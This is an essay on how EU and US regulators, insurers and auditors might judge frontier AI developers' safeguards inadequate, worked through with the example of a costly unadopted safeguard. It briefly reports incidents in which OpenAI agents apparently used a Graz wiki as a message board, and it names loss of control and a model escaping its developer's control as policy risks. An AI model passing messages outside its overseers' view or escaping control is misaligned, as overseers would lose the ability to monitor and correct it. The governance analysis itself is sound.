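The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

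On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, some of which had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents.

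Regnier clearly thought several developers' safeguards were inadequate, but he was answering a question at a daily press briefing, and his remark has no legal effect. To fine a company, the Commission must notify it of preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, let it see the evidence, and then adopt a decision, which the company can challenge in court. The Commission can require mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a substantiated concern about that company's model. Regnier cited no evaluation and did not say which duty anyone had breached.

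The Commission's first case may be about late reporting, a narrower issue than whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI filed an incident report about the Graz wiki, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen, citing press reports, writes that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the report was late, the Commission could prove a breach by comparing the date OpenAI learned of the incident with the date it filed the report, which is much easier than proving that a safeguard was too weak.

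### The unadopted safeguard under the AI Act

The Commission could probably require the unadopted safeguard, but the process would be long. The AI Office would evaluate one developer's model and show that its existing protections leave a serious gap, for instance because testers got past them. The evaluation could not measure whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 0.05%, but Article 93 requires only a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission also would not have to prove that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented a particular disaster, a point on which a negligence plaintiff could narrowly lose.

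The developer would reply that the safeguard is neither necessary nor appropriate, and it would have some good arguments. Nobody has tried the safeguard, it costs $300 million a year, and something cheaper might achieve most of the benefit. The developer could offer the cheaper measure during the structured dialogue. If the Commission accepted the offer and made it binding, the case would end with a real improvement but without the safeguard.

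If the Commission insisted on the safeguard, the developer could not defend itself by pointing out that its competitors lack it too. The request would bind only that developer, so the Commission would have to evaluate the other companies' models before asking the same of them. Those later cases should be quicker, because every developer has the same gap and the Commission could reuse its reasoning. For any developer with a turnover of more than $10 billion, the maximum fine would exceed the safeguard's yearly cost.

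### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. It also requires them to publish a report before releasing a new model and to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains that they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

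The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces its risks, but no provision sets a maximum level of risk. The law does require a developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which points developers towards existing industry practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This is a fair argument for the law, since a company can abandon a voluntary practice when competition gets harder. But a law that makes existing practice a duty gives regulators no basis for finding that practice inadequate.

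Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators in both states had voted for more than this. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed the next year (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also barred such releases, but Hochul's amendments removed the ban. "Unreasonable risk"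 is vague, but it sets a minimum standard. An official could have used Hand's formula to argue, before any harm occurred, that leaving out the unadopted safeguard made the risk unreasonable.

Neither law as it stands could require the unadopted safeguard, because no developer's framework mentions it. A developer that adopted the safeguard and wrote it into its framework would risk a fine each time it fell short, while competitors that hadn't promised the safeguard would not face that risk. A cautious lawyer might advise using the safeguard but leaving it out of the framework.

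*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" now that several companies say their models may help people make biological weapons. The best argument for transparency laws was always that they would prepare for stricter ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he supported them for this reason. In an essay of June 2026, he argues that when nobody knew what form the risks would take, detailed requirements might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would show legislators what to require later. On this view, SB 53 succeeded if mandatory minimum standards follow, and California has begun to consider mandatory standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank,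 finds that frontier AI laws in the United States and abroad are converging on safety frameworks, disclosure and risk assessment. Legislators, like developers, may be settling on a common practice that is easy to copy.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The ban on deception requires companies to keep their promises, while the ban on unfairness sets a minimum standard whatever they have promised. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A developer could fail this test by advertising a safeguard it does not use, but probably not by omitting the safeguard and making no claims about it.

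A practice can be unfair whatever the company said about it. Since 1994 the statute has treated a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test is close to Hand's formula, with the added condition that consumers could not have protected themselves, and it does not mention custom.

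The FTC first had to establish that it could apply this test to security. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times and stole payment card details from more than 600,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham replied that Congress had never given the FTC power over cybersecurity, and that the agency had never told companies what security it expected. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that the statute itself gave Wyndham enough notice, because a company can weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and Wyndham settled a few months later.

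*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limited what the agency could do with this power. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found the laboratory's security unfair and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A different appeals court assumed that the security was unfair but struck down the order, because the order did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. A judge asked to punish a violation would have had to guess what was reasonable. Since then, the FTC has written more specific security orders.

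Under *LabMD*, the FTC could not order a frontier developer simply to make its models reasonably safe. An order requiring the unadopted safeguard would face less of an obstacle, because it would name a particular precaution. The word "likely" in the FTC's test is a harder problem. When the same appeals court suspended the LabMD order in 2016 while it considered the case, it doubted that a low-probability injury could count as likely, however large. The final judgment did not settle the question. If the court's doubt was right, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would not meet the test until it happened.

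The FTC would also have to show injury to "consumers", and most victims of a catastrophe would never have used the developer's product. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) helps the agency here. The case concerned a website that let users create cheques without verifying that they owned the accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers. An appeals court held the website's practice unfair, even though other people had committed the fraud and the victims were not its customers. A model that helps a stranger attack a power grid resembles this fairly closely.

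If the FTC overcame these difficulties, it could write a rule for a whole industry as well as sue individual companies. The procedure is slow, and the FTC must have reason to believe that the unfair practice is "prevalent". Developers usually defend a practice by saying that everyone does it, but under this provision that would help the FTC meet the condition for making a rule.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Subpoenas gather evidence without determining whether a company broke the law.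 If the agency brings a case, deception would be easier to prove than unfairness, since it could compare the companies' statements about safety with their internal documents. But a deception case would not settle whether the safeguards were good enough, which an unfairness case would have to address.

### Proposals for a power to block models

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)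 said the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay, which offers legislators several options. A government agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was not independent or lacked proper access, or if an evaluation found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. It could require a safeguard the developer had not adopted only if the developer or an outside evaluator had already found the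 remaining risk significant. If both judged the risk acceptable, perhaps because every other model carried the same risk, the agency could not require the safeguard.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October, was much narrower. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a model could be blocked only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, reached the same thresholds of deaths, injuries or damage as in SB 53, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no other federal body could suspend a model's development or use.

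The main obstacle to an industry-wide finding is the requirement that the harm be imminent, rather than the thresholds, which TechSpot mocked for apparently tolerating 49 deaths. The catastrophes that worry people most, including the one in the example of the unadopted safeguard, would easily exceed those thresholds. But that catastrophe has about a one in 12,000 chance of happening in any given month, and a judge is unlikely to call that imminent. A requirement of imminence suits a model that is about to help someone carry out an attack, but it excludes a small risk that every developer runs year after year, which is the kind of risk the safeguard reduces.

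*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also criticises the draft bill for having the judge decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also objects that Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model and that the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so only Congress could raise the requirements. He compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, which he says would make it easier to block a model and would license the evaluators.

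*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft as a translation of the June framework that left out some of what the company wants. He also admitted the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to revise it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

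That fear has some basis. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. So the American government can already restrict a model without saying what would make it safe enough. A company in that position might reasonably want a judge to check such orders. But published standards that apply to every developer would also protect it from arbitrary treatment, since officials would have to show which requirement it had failed. The draft would deny Commerce the power to write such standards, and without them it is hard to see how the department could find the whole industry's safeguards inadequate.

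At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He wrote that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from negligence suits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points, though he still considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to an earlier essay in the series, arguing that the head of the company winning the race should not set its pace. His objection is a good reason to read Amodei's drafting closely, but a rule proposed by a developer may still be sound.

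The most relevant idea in the November outline, as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), is to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This drops the condition of imminence and ties the required protection to a model's capabilities, regardless of what other developers have in place. Whether a regulator could use it to require the unadopted safeguard depends on who decides which improvements correspond to which capabilities. If each developer decided in its own safety framework, the law would work much like SB 53. If an agency decided, it could require the safeguard for every model above a threshold, and all the developers would be in breach as soon as the rule took effect.

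## Insurers and what a price or a refusal says about safeguards

An insurer has a financial reason to judge a developer's safeguards, because it may have to pay if they fail. It can do this before any harm occurs and without a statute that defines adequate safety. But safeguards matter to an insurer only as far as they change what it expects to pay, and that payout may be a tiny part of the harm.

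### How an insurer judges

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to other people. If a frontier developer buys it, the developer pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a set limit. The insurer charges a yearly premium for this cover. The fair premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay in an average year. Actual premiums are higher because insurers add their costs, a profit and a margin for whatever they can't estimate.

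An insurer can also make cover conditional on particular precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use multi-factor authentication. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests that an AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The insurer can add an exclusion, a policy term that removes a kind of loss from the cover, or refuse to sell a policy.

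A condition of coverage reveals the most about safeguards, because it shows which precaution the insurer considers worth having. A premium also reflects the developer's size, the state of the law and the insurer's uncertainty, so a high one may have little to do with how careful the developer is. An insurer can exclude a risk or refuse coverage without examining the developer's safeguards, so either decision may reveal nothing about them.

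If every insurer required a precaution that no developer takes, that would amount to a finding that the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate. It would have some force even if the law didn't require insurance. Trout notes that business customers practically insist that their suppliers carry general liability and cyber policies, so a developer that couldn't get them would lose sales.

### The argument over insurers as regulators

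In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can act as private regulators. As Trout reports their argument, an insurer must estimate how likely harm is and decide which precautions are worthwhile, as a regulator does when it sets standards. After an accident, it verifies the harm and determines who caused it, as a court does. Insurers have inspected customers' premises, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid for any accident it prevents, so it has a reason to reduce risks even though they create demand for its product.

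American car insurers probably came closest to judging a whole industry's safeguards inadequate. They developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags, which carmakers had gone to court to resist. But they insured drivers and had no contract with the manufacturers, so they needed a regulator to turn their opinion into a requirement. Trout thinks they cooperated because a few large insurers can coordinate more easily than millions of drivers can, but he adds that such cooperation is rare.

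*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, makes the case against relying on insurers to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays to reduce a customer's risk may lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because the risk is now smaller and the rival didn't pay to reduce it. Insurers competing for market share may also charge too little. And because a liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable, it can save money by helping the customer avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research on employment insurance that found insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued.

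Both sides have good examples, and nobody disputes that insurers sometimes reduce harm. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews give some idea of when. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, or improved matters only slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. The second result is encouraging for anyone who wants insurers to deal with catastrophes. But storage tanks are numerous and leak often enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, whereas no insurer has ever paid a claim for an AI catastrophe.

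### Trout's framework

Trout wants a general method for predicting when insurance will reduce harm. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI products, so he has an interest in the answer. He says that the company did not fund the research, and that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it.

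Trout begins with the problems that exist before a firm buys any insurance. If liability and competition already led the firm to take the right amount of care, an insurer could not improve on that. He calls anything that pushes care away from that amount a distortion, and insurance could do at most as much good as removing the distortions would.

He then adds moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. It grows with the policy limit, because a developer with more cover has less of its own money at risk. He weighs this against everything insurers do to reduce losses, from inspections to research. If their efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it, insurance has what he calls a net regulatory effect.

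Trout finds large distortions in how frontier AI developers guard against catastrophes. The developers are racing for market share, and a precaution against a rare disaster wins few customers. Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, so each developer has a reason to leave it to the others. One developer's disaster could also turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power, but a careless developer would bear only part of that harm. He also thinks start-up founders tend to be overconfident. He had previously argued that the main problem was developers' inability to pay large damages, and he was surprised to conclude that it mattered less than these other problems.

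Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive at best. It includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer researchers said it should have a "much" higher priority. Trout infers that researchers were most worried about neglect of catastrophic risks. This is reasonable, but the survey measured opinions about the field, not what developers do.

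How much insurers would achieve depends on the buyer, the risk and the insurer. Some features of frontier AI would help. There are only a few developers, so an insurer could afford to inspect each one closely, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. But the technology changes quickly, which makes it hard for insurers to know which precautions will be worth paying for. Trout finds that insurers do best when they specialise in one industry, and better still when they are mutuals (insurers owned by their customers). He reports that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be effective.

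A single insurer covering the whole market can also invest in safety without losing the benefit to a rival. But Trout says this arrangement has a serious problem under negligence law, because in practice courts mostly compare a defendant with the best practices in its industry, despite cases like *The T.J. Hooper*. If the insurer persuaded one frontier developer to adopt a safeguard that none of them used, it would give plaintiffs evidence against all the others it covered. It would therefore have a reason to bring laggards up to the industry's standard but not to raise that standard. Trout prefers strict liability partly because the insurer would then pay for the harm whatever the industry's custom was. He thinks an insurer might still raise the standard under negligence, for instance if the risk was very high or if doing so made its losses more predictable.

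### What developers can buy

Most American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Many insurers base these policies on standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO now offers. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, but only in the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

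Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July 2026 that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. She called it "an industry-wide reaction to the explosion of AI", but said nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply them. The new wording may make little difference for catastrophes because, according to Trout, existing policies almost certainly already exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

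Developers' own insurance cover appears to be small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained some cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), the report put the amount at up to $300 million but said this was disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering self-insuring by setting aside investors' money to pay claims. If the $300 million figure is right, it equals one year's cost of the unadopted safeguard.

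Anthropic warned in the IPO prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the prospectus adds that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

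Insurance has already fallen short in a case without a catastrophe. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright suit. The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic has promised to compensate some parties for certain losses without a cap. Anthropic does have other money to draw on. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

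A prospectus is a poor source of balanced risk estimates. Companies list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned, and they lose little by including a warning about inadequate insurance. Anthropic's warning is still useful, because the company knows what insurers have offered it and would be liable to investors for a false statement.

### What the safeguard would save

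Suppose a developer that hasn't adopted the safeguard has an insurance policy with a $1 billion limit and no deductible. A catastrophe would use up the whole limit, so with a 0.1% chance of one each year, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. The safeguard would halve the chance to 0.05% and the expected payment to $500,000. If the insurer passed on the entire saving, the developer would spend $300 million a year on the safeguard to reduce its premium by $500,000 a year.

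The saving grows in proportion to the limit. To find the limit at which the premium alone would justify the safeguard, divide the cost by the reduction in risk:

$300 million ÷ 0.0005 = $600 billion

| Policy limit | Why this figure | Yearly fall in the fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Highest figure that Semafor gives for OpenAI | $150,000 |
| $1 billion | Round number for comparison | $500,000 |
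| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most any company can buy | $10 million |
| $600 billion | Limit at which the safeguard pays for itself | $300 million |

No company could buy $600 billion of cover, which is thirty times Trout's ceiling and more than half of the $1.1 trillion surplus that he says all American property and casualty insurers hold together. Even though the insurer in this example would know exactly how effective the safeguard was and would price it perfectly, the developer would have almost no financial reason to adopt it, because the insurer would bear only $1 billion of a $2 trillion loss.

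A premium would be even less useful for some other precautions. One that halved the damage from a catastrophe, instead of its probability, would also prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. But the insurer would pay out its full $1 billion whether the damage was $2 trillion or $1 trillion, so the fair premium would not fall. The calculation also assumes that the developer would be liable for every catastrophe. If it could win some of the lawsuits, perhaps by pointing out that no other developer used the safeguard either, the insurer would save less.

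Actual premiums would probably be much higher than the fair price. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a frontier developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. That is 60 to 100 times the fair price in the example. A 10% premium would be fair only if a catastrophe happened every ten years. Insurers more likely charge so much because they have no idea how often one will happen.

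High prices could make discounts more valuable, but probably not enough to pay for the safeguard. At 10% of the coverage, a $1 billion policy would cost $100 million a year, and halving the price for a developer with the safeguard would save the developer $50 million, a sixth of the safeguard's cost. It is also hard to see why an insurer that could not estimate the risk would be confident that the safeguard had halved it.

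### A mandate and a mutual

Trout concludes that developers will not voluntarily buy enough insurance against catastrophes, and that insurers will not offer it. He proposes a law that would require a few frontier developers to insure themselves against specified catastrophes for about $2 billion or more each. Their policies could not exclude critical infrastructure failure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement with a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating.

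He contrasts this with a broader law that would require many AI companies to insure against all sorts of harm up to about $100 million, but would allow exclusions. He thinks insurers would happily sell this coverage but would exclude catastrophes, spread their attention over many small customers and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

Insurers would probably not volunteer for the stricter version. Trout expects them to refuse policies much above $500 million, so he would have the government press the developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers didn't, the government could force insurers to set up a joint underwriting association, in which they would share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout prefers the mutual because its members would keep any money it saved and could lend it their engineers. His model is the mutual that American nuclear operators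 formed after Three Mile Island.

Trout's employer might benefit from a law that made AI insurance compulsory, but his proposal is not obviously self-serving. The developers would own the mutual, and he thinks a mandate is hard to justify for small and medium product accidents, which his employer and similar start-ups cover.

Premiums under this mandate would still do little to get developers to adopt the safeguard. At 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $200 million a year. Even if the insurer offered a free policy to any developer with the safeguard, the developer would lose $100 million a year by adopting it. The mutual would have to make the safeguard a condition of membership, but its expected savings on claims would give it no reason to do so. If the mutual had five members, the safeguard would cost them a total of $1.5 billion a year and reduce the mutual's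 expected claims by $5 million.

The members might have a better reason to require the safeguard, because one developer's catastrophe would damage the others. If a catastrophe would wipe $600 billion off the members' combined value, requiring the safeguard would pay for itself. That loss is plausible, since in 2025 Trout put the market value of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, in the low trillions of dollars. Each developer already has some reason to adopt the safeguard to avoid such losses, but acting alone it considers only its own losses and not its rivals'. A mutual could consider every member's losses, and could impose the cost of the safeguard on all members at once so that none fell behind.

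So the mutual's main advantage would be to let competitors agree on a precaution that each avoids when acting alone. They might not agree, because the members would be the same companies that had all decided to do without the safeguard, and under negligence law they would have the reason Trout identifies to leave the industry's standard unchanged.

### What a refusal means

*Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026) reports that an insurance executive at Liberty used those words about the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. Insurers often cover careless people, so their reluctance to cover this risk doesn't by itself make the warning a signal that the safeguards are bad. A driver with several crashes, for example, can usually get a policy at a high price, because insurers know roughly how often such drivers crash again.

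Trout lists the usual criteria for an insurable risk. Many customers should face similar and independent chances of loss. Losses should be accidental, with a clear time, place, cause and amount. The insurer should be able to calculate the chance of a loss, and customers should be able to afford the premium. None of these criteria directly concerns how careful the customer is. Catastrophic AI risk does badly on most of them, so an insurer could refuse to cover it even if every developer had excellent safeguards.

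Many insurers might refuse to cover a group of AI developers who could all fail together, even if they would gladly cover the same developers as independent risks. Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion policy to each of five developers, and each developer has a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophe that triggers the full payout. The insurer expects to pay an average of $5 million a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of paying all five claims in one year is one in a quadrillion. If one shared weakness would make all five fail together, the average is still $5 million, but there is a 0.1% chance each year of losing $5 billion at once, which many insurers could not survive.

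Developers who use much the same safeguards are likely to share weaknesses, since an attack that gets past one developer's safeguards may get past the rest. If an insurer refused cover for this reason, the refusal would show that the industry's safeguards are alike, but not that they are inadequate, because developers with identical and excellent safeguards would also tend to fail together.

An insurer's refusal can have little to do with the customer. After the attacks of September 2001, affordable terrorism cover became scarce in the United States because insurers had discovered that they faced enormous losses they had never priced, not because office buildings had become less well guarded. Insurers came back once the government agreed to share the largest losses.

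Insurers would behave differently depending on why they refuse cover. An insurer worried about safeguards would offer better terms to the developers with the best protection and tell the others what to change. In the late 1990s, for instance, insurers excluded losses from the year 2000 computer bug but also pressed customers to fix their systems. An insurer worried about size would cover the first few hundred million dollars and refuse to go higher, whatever the developer did. An insurer worried about shared weaknesses would cover one or two developers and then stop, or cap its total payment for any single event. If insurers could not measure the risk, their quotes would vary widely, and specialists with their own engineers might offer cover where general insurers refused.

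From what is publicly known, insurers seem to limit or refuse cover more because the possible losses are large and poorly understood than because safeguards are poor. OpenAI reportedly obtained some cover, but far too little for a catastrophe, and Trout's insurers would cover no more than roughly $500 million. The ISO exclusions apply to losses that arise from generative AI, so an insurer could add one to the policy of a furniture shop with a chatbot. Such exclusions can hardly reflect a judgment of how well OpenAI guards against biological weapons. In its prospectus, Anthropic also cites insurers' limited capacity and expertise, though it would naturally prefer that explanation to one about its own safeguards.

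*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the retreat as an economic problem and proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market that would speed up adoption. Helping insurers return makes sense if they are refusing cover because they lack data or capital, but if they are refusing because the safeguards are poor, a subsidy would hide a warning that developers and the public ought to know about. Anyone who wants to bring insurers back should therefore first find out why they left.

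Insurers' files would be the best evidence, since they would show whether engineers examined a developer's models before the insurer turned it down. No insurer appears to have published such a file. A researcher or regulator could learn almost as much by asking several insurers for two quotes on the same developer, one with a safeguard that no developer has adopted and one without it. If an insurer offered cover only with the safeguard, its refusal to offer cover without it would be a judgment on the developer's precautions, and would apply to the whole industry. If the insurer refused both times, the researcher or regulator could ask again with a much lower limit, or with the government paying everything above a certain amount. An insurer that then agreed to cover the developer without the safeguard would show that it had objected to the size of the loss.

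## Auditors and standards bodies, and the criteria they judge by

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer without explaining why, but an auditor has to give reasons, based on how the firm's practice compares with the written audit criteria. The auditor gives a clean opinion after finding no important departure from the criteria, and an adverse opinion if the firm falls seriously short of them, whether or not the criteria themselves are good.

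An auditor can condemn a whole industry's practice only if the criteria come from outside that industry. This has happened in accounting. For decades airlines and shops rented planes and buildings on long leases and left most of what they owed off their balance sheets. Accounting standards allowed this, so auditors gave clean opinions. In 2016 the American and international boards that write those standards decided that nearly all leases had to appear on the balance sheet. The international board had estimated that listed companies were leaving off more than 85% of their roughly $3.3 trillion in lease commitments. Under the new criteria, from 2019 a large listed company that carried on as before could no longer expect a clean opinion, even though it was doing what its whole industry had done for decades.

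### What counts as an audit

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of outside scrutiny, including tests of what a model can do. A test result becomes part of an audit only when somebody compares it with a requirement. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days to see how much it might speed up AI research. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

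Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose little danger of catastrophe, and a reviewer considers whether the evidence supports that conclusion. After an audit, an accredited body can certify that a firm meets a published standard. The certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. How reassuring this is depends on what the standard requires.

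Suppose an auditor judges a developer by the developer's own safety policy, and the developer lacks a safeguard that no developer has adopted. The auditor finds that the developer kept every promise in the policy and gives a clean opinion. The auditor could give every other developer a clean opinion too, because none of their policies mentions the safeguard. An auditor who thought its absence reckless could say so in a separate comment, but would still have to give a clean opinion.

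Audits of this kind can still catch serious failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For about eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. An auditor could find such a gap by comparing the company's description of its filters with its logs.

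### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan so far for auditing AI companies. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR.

They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions. Or it might filter its public service very well but secure the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could copy them and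 run the model without the filters.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models |
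| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
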